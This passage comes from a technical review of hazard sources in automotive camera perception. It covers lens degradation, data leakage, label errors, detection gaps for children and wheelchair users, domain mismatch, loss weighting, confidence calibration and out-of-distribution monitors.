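where *v* is the speed and *r* the radius. Suppose the car may not exceed 3 m/s², the limit that Molloy and McDermid give for normal operation. In a bend with a radius of 200 metres, this allows about 24 m/s, or 88 km/h. If the camera's estimate is 300 metres, the software allows 30 m/s, and the actual acceleration is 900 / 200 = 4.5 m/s². An engineer can turn this into a requirement by working out how large an error in the estimated radius the car can tolerate.

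Molloy and McDermid demonstrate the method with a partial analysis and do not measure how many hazards it finds or misses. The causes they list are also general, such as "Environmental Factors obscure markings", but CV-HAZOP can supply the missing detail.

### The search step by step

The two methods work well together, one supplying the dangerous errors and the other their possible visual causes. A team could proceed as follows, here for the lane-centring camera:

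1. Write down the task and the ODD, for instance keeping to the lane on motorways in daylight, including on wet roads.
2. List the outputs that the vehicle relies on, such as lane markings and curvature. Apply the ten guide words to each and keep the deviations that could be hazardous. One would be "more lane markings than exist".
3. Go through the CV-HAZOP entries from light source to camera. Strike out those that cannot occur in the ODD, and record why.
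4. Rewrite the remaining entries as concrete situations. "Light source: position" and "objects: reflectance" might become "low sun shines on a wet tar seam beside the lane marking".
5. Connect each situation to the output deviations it could cause. The shining seam could look like an extra marking.
6. Search the training and test images for each situation, and note which images show it. Collect or stage the ones that are missing.
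7. Run the network on these images. If it fails, the team has found a triggering condition, and still has to trace the insufficiency behind it.

Several people should do steps 2 to 5 separately and then compare their results, as Zendel and colleagues did, because each person will overlook different things. Molloy and McDermid warn that the work can grow quickly through a "combinatorial explosion". They advise choosing a suitable level of detail and noting when a guide word only repeats an earlier result.

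### When the camera itself degrades

The search should include the camera, because it can change the image while the scene stays the same. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) sort the causes by origin in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*. They assign external causes (glare, raindrops and dirt on the lens) to ISO 21448 as performance limits and triggering conditions. They class ageing parts, dead pixels, lost calibration and errors in the camera's own software as faults under ISO 26262. Abrecht and colleagues, however, list an ageing sensor under distribution shift over time. The ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 processes could both miss a lens that slowly turns hazy, so a team should decide explicitly which one covers it.

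Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, altered KITTI images in 130 ways and ran six object detectors on them to find out how much such problems matter. They measured average precision for cars, a score that falls when a detector misses cars or reports false ones. The table gives the range across the four detectors that use a single camera. For dirt, scratches and raindrops, Ceccarelli and Secci laid several different pictures over each image.

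| Condition | Average score (%) | Score with the worst overlay (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 86–89 | – |
| Dirt on the lens | 84–88 | 74–78 |
| Scratched or broken lens | 82–87 | 60–72 |
| Raindrops on the lens | 67–74 | 21–41 |

The six detectors tolerated most dirt, but a bad pattern of raindrops left some nearly useless. Lens flare, the bright spots that the sun creates inside the optics, lowered one detector's score from 89% to 57%. Ice and condensation severely affected all six. Five hundred dead pixels lowered no detector's score by more than about four points. Strong blur pushed every score below 60% even though a person could still make out the vehicles, so engineers cannot judge by eye whether an image is good enough for a detector.

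Ceccarelli and Secci also fed altered images to a simulated self-driving car. The car collided 4 times in 150 runs with clean images. With altered images, most collisions occurred in turns, while the car could usually still avoid a vehicle directly ahead. A lens problem may therefore be tolerable for emergency braking but dangerous for steering.

These figures help a team decide what to test first, but they do not predict how a current system will behave. The detectors date from 2020 or earlier, the score covers only cars, and an overlay does not reproduce all the effects of real water on light. A team should therefore repeat the experiment on its own network. Possenti and colleagues provide software for this with 41 camera effects at four severity levels, and *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) adds artificial dirt, water blur and scratches to an existing driving dataset.

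*Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) distinguishes three software approaches: restoring the image, adapting the network to bad conditions, and detecting the obstruction. Detection seems the safest when dirt completely covers part of the view, because restoring that part would be guesswork. Once it detects dirt, the car can slow down or clean the lens. However, according to *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026), an ultrasonic cleaner costs over 100 euros and serves only one camera, and water-repellent sprays work only temporarily.

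### A world that changes after training

Training relies on the mix of images being the same in use as in development, but seasons, fashions and new technology change this mix. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of the electric scooter, which developers did not foresee and many datasets lack, so a network will generally classify its rider as a pedestrian.

Mistaking a scooter rider for a pedestrian can be dangerous, even though the car still detects a person. *MicroVision* (Rasch and Pai, 2026) explains that a scooter rider can look like a pedestrian from afar while travelling about as fast as a cyclist. Software that expects a walking speed of 5 km/h predicts that the person will move about 3 metres in two seconds. At 20 km/h the rider covers 11 metres in that time, and may already be in front of the car.

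Research has been slow to follow. *Towards Autonomous Riding* (2025) found no more than ten papers in three years on detecting riders and e-scooters. Rasch and Pai found that existing open datasets often leave out e-scooters or label their riders simply as "person". They recorded their own images in Gothenburg over a year, with 5,091 labelled scooter riders, and trained three detectors on them. The best reached a mean average precision of 0.726 across pedestrians, riders and parked vehicles. Current networks can evidently learn to distinguish scooter riders from pedestrians when trained on suitable images. But Rasch and Pai filmed from bicycles, from scooters and on foot, so a carmaker would still need images taken from a car, and the score does not measure how badly an older network handles scooters.

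Measurements of one vehicle camera network over several years are hard to find. Recent work on driving data covers parts of the question:

- *Enhanced Drift-Aware Computer Vision Architecture for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that a detector's accuracy fell by almost 40% under changed conditions. Its authors chose these conditions themselves, including different lighting and sign positions, so the figure does not measure what time does to a network.
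- *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) found differences between weeks of real road tests. Some weeks had more U-turns, more large vehicles cutting in or temporary changes to the road. These shifts distorted comparisons of driving performance, but the work did not test camera perception.

The closest multi-year comparison is *Constellation Dataset* (2024), which used images from a camera fixed high above a city intersection. It trained one detector on images from 2019 and 2020 and another on images from 2023. The second detector did significantly better on test images from 2023. Changes in the street are a plausible reason, although the two sets of training images may also differ in other ways. Outside traffic, *Drift Happens* (2026) used a century of school portraits to confirm that accuracy declines as the gap between training and test years grows.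 The size of the effect varies. In natural terrain, *WildScenes* (2023) found that training on images from the same season as the test images raised the score for grass only slightly, from 45.77 to 47.16.

Together these results suggest that change over time can harm a network's performance, but they give no general rate for calculating how long a network stays safe, so each team has to measure this for its own system. It can record new images at fixed intervals, label them by the original rules, and compare the unchanged network's score on them with its original score. A lower score points to a change in the world, the camera or the labelling. The team should also keep a list of foreseeable changes, such as new traffic signs or newly legal types of vehicle, and name someone to review it. Monitoring vehicles in use can reveal unforeseen changes.

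### Cars, trains and aircraft

How much each of the three sources matters depends on the machine. All three are serious for a car driving in a city, because almost anything can appear on a public street and the street changes constantly.

A train follows a known track, so its operator can survey the whole route and specify much more of what the camera will see than is possible for a car. Collecting data that covers those scenes may still be harder. People and obstacles on the track are rare, so ordinary journeys yield few pictures of them. A train also needs a long distance to stop, so the system must recognise them while they occupy only a few pixels. Plants, seasons and building work change the view along the line.

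A camera that helps an aircraft land has a still narrower task. Runway markings follow common standards and change slowly, and the operator can list the permitted airports, but the camera must cope with many approach angles and many lighting and weather conditions. The specification leaves gaps even for this task. Molloy and McDermid show a system for finding the painted centre lines of runways and taxiways that also detected the joints between the concrete slabs.

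## Finding the sources in the data

After recording its images, a team can audit them for four hazard sources: leakage, poor labels, data bias and domain mismatch. It should check for leakage first, because the other checks rely on test results, which leakage inflates. Labels come next, because the team can compare how well its network detects children and adults only if annotators have marked both correctly.

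### Leakage between training and test images

Suppose a team films at ten frames per second and assigns each frame at random, 80% to training and 20% to testing. A car at 50 km/h moves only 1.4 metres between frames. Both neighbours of a test frame also land in the test set 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so 96% of the test frames have a near-copy in the training set.

Assigning whole recordings to one set removes these near-copies, but cars often pass the same place in several recordings. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) measured the effect on networks that use sensor data to map lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings. One of the datasets, nuScenes, has 1,000 driving sequences that cover only about 5 square kilometres of Boston and Singapore. Each sequence belongs to a single set, yet 79% of the validation samples and 86% of the test samples lie within five metres of a training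 sample. In Argoverse 2, which covers six US cities, the shares are 45% and 42%.

The researchers redrew the sets so that training and test areas barely overlapped, and retrained the networks. The mean average precision of MapTRv2, a camera-based network, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. Two further results suggest that the networks had memorised streets. With the original sets, one network correctly drew a road edge that no camera image showed. Training on about four times as many frames from the same drives raised the nuScenes score by up to 24.9 points with the original sets, but by at most 0.7 points with the redrawn sets.

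The ranking of the networks stayed largely the same. A developer who only wants to pick the best network may therefore be able to tolerate some leakage, but a safety case requires an accurate estimate of how well that network performs.

Whether a split leaks depends on the task. nuScenes was intended mainly for detecting and tracking road users, who have usually moved on by the next drive, and *Localization Is All You Evaluate* accepts the original split as fair for that purpose. Lane markings and traffic signs stay in place, so the same split can leak when the task is to detect them. A team that reuses a dataset for a new task should check the split again.

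Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from 50 cities, avoids repeating locations across its training, validation and test sets by assigning each city to only one of them. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) reports that the sets were also balanced by region, city size and time of year, so that no set contained, say, only large cities. This method needs many cities to work well. If all the cities share the same style of signs and road markings, testing on them also can't show how a network would perform abroad.

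Information can leak from the test set into training even when their images are completely separate. Willers and colleagues observe that developers often keep training until a network meets its goals on the test set, partly because labelled data is too expensive to replace. Suppose 20 versions of a detector each have a true detection rate of 90%, and the test set shows 1,000 pedestrians. Chance alone gives the measured rates a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points, so if the versions make independent errors, the best of the 20 will score about 91.8% on average. Real versions share many errors, which makes the effect smaller.

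A team can check for leakage as follows:

1. Calculate the distance from each test image to the nearest training image, using the recorded positions.
2. Search for near-identical images, which also works when positions are missing.
3. List every occasion on which somebody ran a network on the test set and passed the result to developers.
4. If the overlap is large, retrain on separate areas and compare the scores. The amount of overlap does not reveal the size of the error.

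The strongest remedy is a test set that developers never receive. Even that set becomes less reliable with use, because developers learn something from every score they see. The team therefore has to limit how often it uses the set and budget for a replacement.

### Labels that omit the difficult cases

A pedestrian without a label counts as background during training, so the network learns to ignore people who look similar. Missing labels in the test data can hide this weakness.

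Suppose a test set shows 1,000 pedestrians and the annotators overlooked 50 difficult ones. The detector finds 900 of the 950 labelled pedestrians and 10 of the other 50. Its measured recall, the share of labelled pedestrians it finds, is 900/950, or 94.7%. Its true recall is 910/1,000, or 91%. The test also counts the 10 correct detections of unlabelled pedestrians as false alarms.

Now suppose engineers improve the detector until it finds 40 of the 50 overlooked pedestrians. True recall rises to 94%, but measured recall stays at 94.7% and the test counts 30 more false alarms, so a team that trusted the labels would keep the old version even though it misses more pedestrians.

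Wrong labels can also make a network look worse than it is. *AutoVDC* (2025) identified 39 wrong annotations in KITTI, including boxes around objects that are almost completely hidden in the camera image. A test would penalize a network for missing these objects, although no camera network could be expected to find them.

#### How many labels are wrong

Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, examined labels that commercial vendors had produced for two driving datasets. They found errors in 32 of the 46 validation scenes of a public dataset from Lyft. In one 15-second scene from their own organisation, annotators had never labelled 24 objects. That scene had failed an audit, so it may be worse than most. The internal auditors had also overlooked one of the missed objects, a motorcycle close to the car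 that was visible for less than a second. The labels were three-dimensional boxes based on laser-scanner and camera data, so the error rates may not apply to boxes drawn on images.

*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2025) describes a new search for pedestrians in 1,497 camera images from the KITTI dataset. Several annotators marked people in each image, and at least eleven then judged each box. The original dataset had 896 pedestrian labels in these images. The new search found 228 pedestrians with no label and 156 whose boxes fitted badly.

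Those figures cover people at least 25 pixels tall, outside the regions that KITTI marks as "don't care". With other limits on size, region and agreement among annotators, the number of overlooked pedestrians ranges from 42 to 683. An auditor therefore has to know what the annotators were supposed to label before calling an omission an error.

The proportions also differ by type of object. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) reports a manual correction of 97 KITTI images that added 430 boxes, 425 of them around cars. Most of these objects were far away, partly hidden or cut off by the edge of the image.

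In the largest recent count of missing labels, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (September 2026), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues relabelled KITTI, Cityscapes and two collections of everyday photographs. The number of labelled objects rose by 60% in KITTI, where the new labels also cover the "don't care" regions, and by 5% in Cityscapes. If only objects at least 40 pixels tall with strong agreement among annotators are counted, the missing labels amount to 2.4% of the original number in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes.

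They then scored the same detectors against both sets of labels. Three of the six detectors show the pattern (average precision in %):

| Detector | KITTI, old labels | KITTI, new labels | Cityscapes, old labels | Cityscapes, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-L | 74.7 | 26.7 | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.3 | 26.7 | 35.9 | 41.0 |
| Grounding DINO | 29.2 | 39.4 | 34.2 | 43.8 |

Penquitt and colleagues describe the rankings as largely stable across the four datasets, but on KITTI, Grounding DINO, which finds objects that match a text description, moved from fourth place to first under the new labels. This is probably because many of its supposed false alarms were real objects. The other two models had trained on KITTI's old labels and apparently learned to ignore the objects its annotators left out. Much of the change in KITTI's labels concerns small objects that annotators were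 never asked to label, so not all of it should count as error.

#### Finding and repairing label errors

Software can look for label errors by comparing the labels with a detector's output. Kang and colleagues built a tool that learns typical sizes and speeds from existing labels, then ranks objects that a detector tracks consistently but nobody labelled. It found 18 of the 24 missed objects in their scene. Such methods did worse on KITTI pedestrians, missing up to 66% of the errors according to Penquitt and colleagues.

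In the worked example, if the team reviews the ten false alarms and adds the missing labels, measured recall becomes 910/960, or 94.8%. The other 40 pedestrians are still missing from the labels, because neither the annotators nor the detector found them. People should therefore also label a random sample of test images from scratch, without seeing the detector's output.

If this sample shows that the labels omit a share *m* of all pedestrians, a cautious team can assume that the detector finds none of them:

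true recall ≥ measured recall × (1 − m)

In the example, this gives 94.7% × 0.95 = 90%, just under the true 91%. The formula assumes that the existing labels are correct.

Quick relabelling can add more errors than it removes. This happened when Penquitt and colleagues asked eleven people a single question about each box, whether it showed a pedestrian. Their best procedure asked separately whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing, and collected more answers when people disagreed. It took about 125 seconds of work per box instead of 38. Even careful relabelling misses some objects. Expert reviewers estimated that the 2026 labels omit 3.8% of the objects in Cityscapes and 11.6% in KITTI.

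If money is short, it should go to the test labels first. Abrecht and colleagues note that a little label noise in training may help a network generalise, while errors in the test labels distort every decision based on the test results.

### Data bias and the people whom detectors miss

Some groups, such as wheelchair users, are rare on real streets, and developers add further imbalance when they choose where and when to record and which images to keep. They may also skew the data deliberately by adding images of a rare group, which can change how the network performs on everyone else.

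Counting who appears in the data is a useful start. Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, recorded the apparent age, sex, skin tone and means of transport of more than 90,000 people in six datasets. Over 90% were adults and about 1% were children. Users of wheelchairs and personal mobility devices made up less than 1%.

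Children make up far more than 1% of the population, so their real-world frequency alone probably does not explain their share of the data. Recording during school hours, for example, could have lowered it. The counting rules may also have lowered it, since annotators marked someone as a child only when it was clear, and the selection favoured people who appeared large in the image.

#### Miss rates by age, sex and skin tone

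Counting the people from a rare group in a dataset does not show whether a detector works worse for them. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors for such differences on four sets of European and US street images. Annotators labeled the age of 20,115 pedestrians, 591 of them children, and added 16,070 gender labels. Existing labels gave the skin tone of 3,513 people in one US dataset. The test covered only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing blocking them. The table gives the average percentage of pedestrians that the detectors missed.

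| Group | Day | Night | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8 | 37.7 | 23.8 |
| Children | 41.3 | 63.2 | 43.9 |
| Men | 17.2 | 33.2 | 20.3 |
| Women | 17.3 | 36.6 | 21.5 |
| Lighter skin | 27.3 | 47.2 | 30.2 |
| Darker skin | 27.2 | 44.0 | 29.7 |

The gap in miss rates between children and adults is large, and it was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. It persisted even in more accurate detectors such as Faster R-CNN, which missed only 5% of adults but 26% of children.

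The average gap for skin tone is only 0.44 points because differences in opposite directions partly cancel out. Three of the four general object detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 points. Three of the four pedestrian detectors missed darker-skinned people more often, though not significantly. The gender gap was 1.19 points overall, but it was close to zero by day and 3.4 points at night.

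An overall score would barely reflect the higher miss rate for children, because they are only 3% of the people with age labels. The average miss rate is 24.3% for everyone and 23.8% for adults alone. Halving the miss rate for children would lower the overall rate by only about 0.6 percentage points.

#### Size or rarity?

The likely reason for the age gap is that children are small. The height of a person in the image is approximately

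h = f · H / Z

where *H* is the person's real height, *Z* the distance and *f* the focal length of the camera in pixels. With *f* = 2,000 and a distance of 40 metres, an adult of 1.75 metres is 88 pixels tall and a child of 1.10 metres is 55. Li and colleagues found that children and undetected pedestrians both tend to have small boxes. This fits the explanation, but it does not rule out that the detectors saw too few children in training.

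A team can separate the two causes by comparing children with adults who appear the same height in the image. If the gap disappears, a higher-resolution camera may help more than extra pictures of children. If it remains, it makes more sense to examine the training data.

*Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) compared groups in a simulator by filling a town with one type of pedestrian at a time. Detection was always worse for children, while gender and skin tone made little difference. The test of skin tone was weak, though, because the simulated pedestrians showed skin only on their faces and hands. As fog thickened, the gaps between groups shrank but detection got worse overall, so a smaller gap alone doesn't prove that a system is safer.

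Li and colleagues tested eight detectors from 2021 or earlier, so the miss rates they found are not a reliable estimate for a current system. The comparison is easy to repeat on a new network.

#### Wheelchair users

Published miss rates for wheelchair users in traffic are hard to find. *PMMA* (2026) introduces a dataset from Polytechnique Montréal that should make them easier to measure, and tests seven detectors on it. The dataset has over 28,000 images covering nine categories of pedestrians with mobility aids.

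Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, studied a related task, recognising the type of wheelchair so that an automated vehicle can accommodate it. They trained networks on one image collection and tested them on 467 of their own images. The convolutional networks, a common type for image recognition, did well on clean images but worse on strongly blurred ones. These results do not show how often a car would overlook a person in a wheelchair.

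Part of the shortage arises during recording. *WheelPose* (2024) points out that wheelchair users may have difficulty getting through motion-capture equipment. A team that recruits people for staged scenes should check that everyone can take part.

The size of the test set limits what a team can learn about such a group. If the set contains 50 wheelchair users and the detector misses 10, the miss rate is 20%, with a 95% margin of error of about 11 points either way. With 1,000 wheelchair users and the same miss rate, the margin would be about 2.5 points. Both margins hold only if every image shows a different person.

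If the system performs badly on a group because the training data contains too few examples of it, the team can add images or give existing ones more weight. The team should then test all groups again, since the change may cause more false alarms or reduce accuracy elsewhere.

### Domain mismatch

Domain mismatch can exist from the first day of use. Its causes include using a different camera or a simulator, recording in another country, mounting the camera at a different height, and sharpening or compressing images differently.

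The formula for image height shows how much a change of camera can matter. If the production camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels instead of the development camera's 2,000, the adult at 40 metres shrinks from 88 pixels to 44, the same height the development camera would show at 80 metres. A development-camera test result for pedestrians at 40 metres then no longer describes what the car can do at that distance.

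A mismatch in the training data can leave the network without features it needs. A mismatch in the test data hides this, so high test scores are no evidence that the network suits the production car. The two mismatches often occur together because teams tend to draw both sets from the same recordings.

#### Measured losses

*Localization Is All You Evaluate* measures how MapTRv2 performs in unfamiliar cities. On Argoverse 2, the model scored 55.2 on new streets in cities it had trained on, and an average of 45.5 in cities it had not. This loss of about ten points is in addition to the loss from removing leakage. All six cities are in the United States, so the results don't measure how performance changes in another country.

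The results of Li and colleagues may also reflect a mismatch between day and night. The four general detectors missed on average 8% of adults by day and 13% at night, while the four specialised pedestrian detectors missed 29% and 63%. Darkness makes detection harder for any network, but the much steeper rise for the specialised detectors suggests that they had learned from a narrower range of images. CityPersons, a standard benchmark for such detectors, contains only daytime images. The experiment was not designed to test this explanation.

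A network's accuracy may fall on new images because they differ from its training data or because they are harder. Training a second network on the new kind of image helps separate these causes. Suppose a detector trained on German images finds 90% of pedestrians in German test images and 75% in Japanese ones. The same kind of network, trained on an equal number of Japanese images, finds 80% of the Japanese pedestrians. The mismatch between training and test images then explains about 5 points of the 15-point drop. The other 10 reflect harder scenes or differences in labelling.

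The most direct remedy is to record with the production camera, in its final position, in the countries where the car will drive. If that is too expensive for the whole training set, the team should at least do it for the test set. Abrecht and colleagues also say that carefully chosen images from several cameras can be useful in training because they expose the network to more variation. These fixes may not last, because a new lens or an update to the image-processing software can create a new mismatch.

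#### Synthetic images

Computer-generated images can show dangerous situations without endangering anyone, and can include as many examples of rare groups as needed. But they are also a source of hazards. A network may learn to rely on features of the rendering that real images lack. The simulator also has the position of every object, so its labels will include people the camera could not see unless engineers filter them out.

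*WheelPose* generated synthetic images of wheelchair users to improve networks that estimate body posture, and used human reviewers to check the postures for realism. It then measured the benefit on a separate dataset of wheelchair users. A driving team can measure the benefit of synthetic images by training one network on real images alone and another on real and synthetic images together, then comparing both on real test images. It should compare results for each group and condition separately, because performance could improve for wheelchair users but worsen for other groups or conditions.

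Using synthetic material for the test itself is riskier. Tools for finding label errors had a similar problem. They did well in their designers' tests, which used mainly artificial errors, but when Penquitt and colleagues tried three of them on real errors in four datasets, all three did worse than simply sorting the detector's unmatched boxes by confidence. A failure on synthetic images is a reason to investigate, but a pass is weak evidence until the team has shown that real and synthetic versions of the same situations give similar results.

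## Finding the sources in the network and its training

A network trained on good data can still be dangerous. Developers choose its structure, loss function and initial weights, and each choice can have unintended effects. The finished network may also give misleading confidence scores, change its output when nothing relevant in the scene has changed, and work in ways that engineers cannot explain.

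### Errors that cost the same in training

Training minimises the average loss over *N* examples, which statisticians call the empirical risk:

R(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f_θ(xᵢ) is the network's output for example *i*, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ measures the error. Abrecht and colleagues compare this with risk in safety engineering, which combines how often something happens with how severe it is. The average accounts for frequency, because common situations contribute more terms to the sum. Developers have to add severity themselves, for instance as a weight wᵢ:

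R_w(θ) = (1/N) Σ wᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

An unweighted training loss can penalize a dangerous error and a harmless one equally. The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability the network assigns to the correct class. If a pixel shows a person and the network assigns 0.1 to "person" and 0.9 to "road", the loss is −log 0.1, or 2.3. If the pixel shows a bus and the network assigns 0.1 to "bus" and 0.9 to "truck", the loss is also 2.3. The first error might cause the car to drive into the person, while confusing a bus with a truck rarely matters.

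A weight of 10 for every person raises the loss for the person to 23. But it does so even if the network mistakes the person for a cyclist, which is much less dangerous than mistaking them for road. To separate these cases, developers can add a term that depends on both the correct class *y* and each wrong class *k*:

Σ c(y, k) · p_θ(k | x)

where c(y, k) is the cost of mistaking *y* for *k*. If the cost is 10 for road and 1 for cyclist, a probability of 0.9 on the wrong class adds 9 for road and 0.9 for cyclist.

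People also occupy few pixels. An adult who appears 88 pixels tall and 30 wide fills at most 0.13% of a two-megapixel image, so a segmentation network can miss the whole person with little effect on its average performance. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes the same problem in a network that generates video of how a traffic scene might continue. When all parts of the image had equal weight, the background dominated the loss, and the network produced good-looking videos but modelled nearby road users poorly. Its developers therefore gave extra weight to the regions around those road users.

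Weights in the loss can also depend on where an error lies. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give more weight to the parts of an object that are closest to the car. For a truck whose centre is 10 metres away, the simplest version of their formula gives a weight of 10/8 = 1.25 to a point 8 metres away and 10/12 = 0.83 to a point 12 metres away. A predicted box that leaves out the near end of the truck is therefore penalised more than one that leaves out the far end. When they added this loss to SparseDrive, a network that both perceives the scene and plans the car's path, its collision rate fell by nearly 30%.

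Developers can achieve a similar effect without changing the loss by training the network on more images of dangerous situations. Either way, they have to check for side effects. A network penalized heavily for every missed person may start to detect people who are not there, and the car may then brake unnecessarily.

### Architecture, pretraining and compression

Two networks can perform almost equally well on clean images but very differently on poor ones. *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that find objects matching a text description. The researchers pixelated everyday photographs from the COCO dataset to imitate compression and distant objects. The table shows mean average precision in percent.

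| Detector | Clean images | Pixelated images | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World-L | 45.4 | 10.1 | 22% |
| GLIP-T | 46.6 | 26.2 | 56% |
| GLEE-Lite | 53.7 | 26.9 | 50% |
| GLEE-Plus | 60.3 | 42.2 | 70% |
| GLEE-Pro | 61.7 | 51.8 | 84% |

A developer who compared only the clean scores would see little difference between YOLO-World-L and GLIP-T. The three GLEE detectors had the same training but differ in their backbone, the part of a network that extracts features from the image. GLEE-Lite has a small convolutional backbone, and the other two have larger transformers, which relate distant parts of the image to each other.

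More pretraining did not have the same effect. After its first stage of training, GLEE-Pro scored 50.8% on clean images and kept 88% of that score on pixelated ones. After the third stage, it scored 61.7% and kept 84%. Pathak and colleagues conclude that the choice of backbone matters far more for robustness than the amount of pretraining. They expect training on noisy images to help more than further pretraining or fine-tuning on clean images.

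The choice of test images can hide such differences. The same detectors looked about twice as robust on ODinW-13, a group of 13 other datasets, as on COCO. ODinW-13 is much easier than a street scene with several distant pedestrians, because half its images contain a single object and only about 10% of its objects are very small, compared with about 42% in COCO.

A car's computer may be too slow to run the best network, so developers compress the network. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer digits. Distillation trains a small "student" network to imitate a large "teacher". Sathyam and Li (2025) explain in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* that the student may learn to match the teacher's probabilities or its internal features. The student can therefore copy the teacher's mistakes and false confidence. A team should repeat its safety tests on the compressed network,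 because results for the large one may not carry over.

Some choices improve one safety property at the expense of another. Adversarial training adds images that someone has manipulated to cause errors. According to Abrecht and colleagues, it can lower accuracy on ordinary images or make the network less robust to some other disturbances. Suppose it raises the ordinary miss rate for pedestrians from 5% to 6%, but lowers the miss rate near an adversarial patch from 60% to 30%. If patches are present in a share *q* of encounters, the overall miss rates are:

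before: 5% + 55% · q  
after: 6% + 24% · q

The training lowers the total number of misses only if *q* exceeds about 3%. Patches are probably much rarer than that on ordinary roads, though an attacker might put them where a miss does the most harm.

Abrecht and colleagues ask developers to justify such decisions with evidence about possible negative effects. For each choice, a team can record the reason for it, its possible side effect and the test used to check for that effect. The team can also use this record later to find out why a new version fails where the old one did not.

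### Confidence and calibration

A car can handle an uncertain detection more easily than a wrong one with a high confidence score, because it can slow down or rely more on its radar when the score is low. This works only if the scores match how often the network is right.

#### Uncertainty in the data and in the model

Uncertainty in the data, called aleatoric uncertainty, comes from the image itself. A distant figure may cover so few pixels that nobody could tell whether it is a person or a post, and more training would not help. Uncertainty in the model, called epistemic uncertainty, comes from gaps in what the network has learned, for example about an unfamiliar sign, and suitable training images can reduce it.

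A single network can estimate data uncertainty if its developers train it with a suitable loss. Estimating model uncertainty requires more information, which can come from running the network several times with random parts switched off or from comparing several networks.

Suppose five separately trained networks process two images, one of a distant figure and one of a person in an unusual costume. For the distant figure, all five give "person" a probability of 0.5. For the person in costume, they give 0.95, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. The average is 0.5 for both images, but the disagreement over the second suggests a gap in training. Agreement does not rule out a gap, because networks trained on the same images may share it.

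#### Why softmax scores mislead

Most classifiers turn a raw score *z* for each class into a probability with a formula called softmax:

p(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The softmax formula converts raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 for pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle into probabilities, and the pedestrian gets 0.94. The network is not necessarily right 94% of the time when it outputs this value. The probabilities always add up to 1 over a fixed list of classes, so if the object is a deer and the list has no deer class, softmax still divides all the probability among the listed classes.

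The result also depends on the size of the raw scores. Doubling them to 8, 2 and 0 raises the pedestrian's probability to 0.997. Willers and colleagues note that networks with rectified linear units, a common building block, can produce arbitrarily high probabilities for inputs very unlike the training images. Far from the training data, the raw scores of such a network tend to grow in proportion to the distance, so its confidence can increase on inputs where it should decrease.

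#### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. To measure it, engineers sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare the two values in each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions at 0.95 confidence, of which 80 are correct, and 100 at 0.60, of which 60 are correct:

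| Stated confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075, but the worst bin is off by 0.15. A car is most likely to act on the predictions in that bin without a second check. At 0.95 confidence, the car's designers would expect 5 errors in 100 predictions, but they get 20. A team should therefore set a limit for the error in the worst bin as well as for the average error.

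A network can have a low ECE and still not be useful. If it assigns a confidence of 0.7 to every prediction and is right 70% of the time, its ECE is zero, but the car cannot use the confidence to separate correct predictions from wrong ones. A detector's ECE also leaves out every pedestrian the detector misses completely, because there is no prediction to put in a bin.

Developers can reduce overconfidence by dividing all raw scores by a constant that they fit on validation images. In the softmax example, dividing by 2 lowers the pedestrian's probability from 0.94 to 0.74 without changing how the classes rank. But Abrecht and colleagues warn that calibration gets worse on data unlike the training data. A constant that works on clear days may be wrong in fog, so the team should measure calibration separately for each important condition.

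### Detecting unfamiliar input at run time

Because the network's confidence is unreliable on unfamiliar input, many designs add a separate monitor. A typical monitor stores the network's internal features for its training images. While the car drives, the monitor measures how far each new image's features are from their nearest neighbours in the stored set, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection.

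Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested whether such monitors can flag images in which a detector misses people. They ran the detector YOLOv8 on 2,693 COCO photographs and let each monitor reject the images it rated unsafe, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. They then counted how many of the people in the remaining images YOLOv8 had found.

| Monitor | People found in accepted COCO images | People found in accepted bad-weather images |
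|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | – |
| Nearest neighbours | 65.1% | 68.3% |
| Two other standard monitors | 65.4% and 65.5% | 67.8% and 67.3% |
| New failure predictor | 84.5% | 71.4% |

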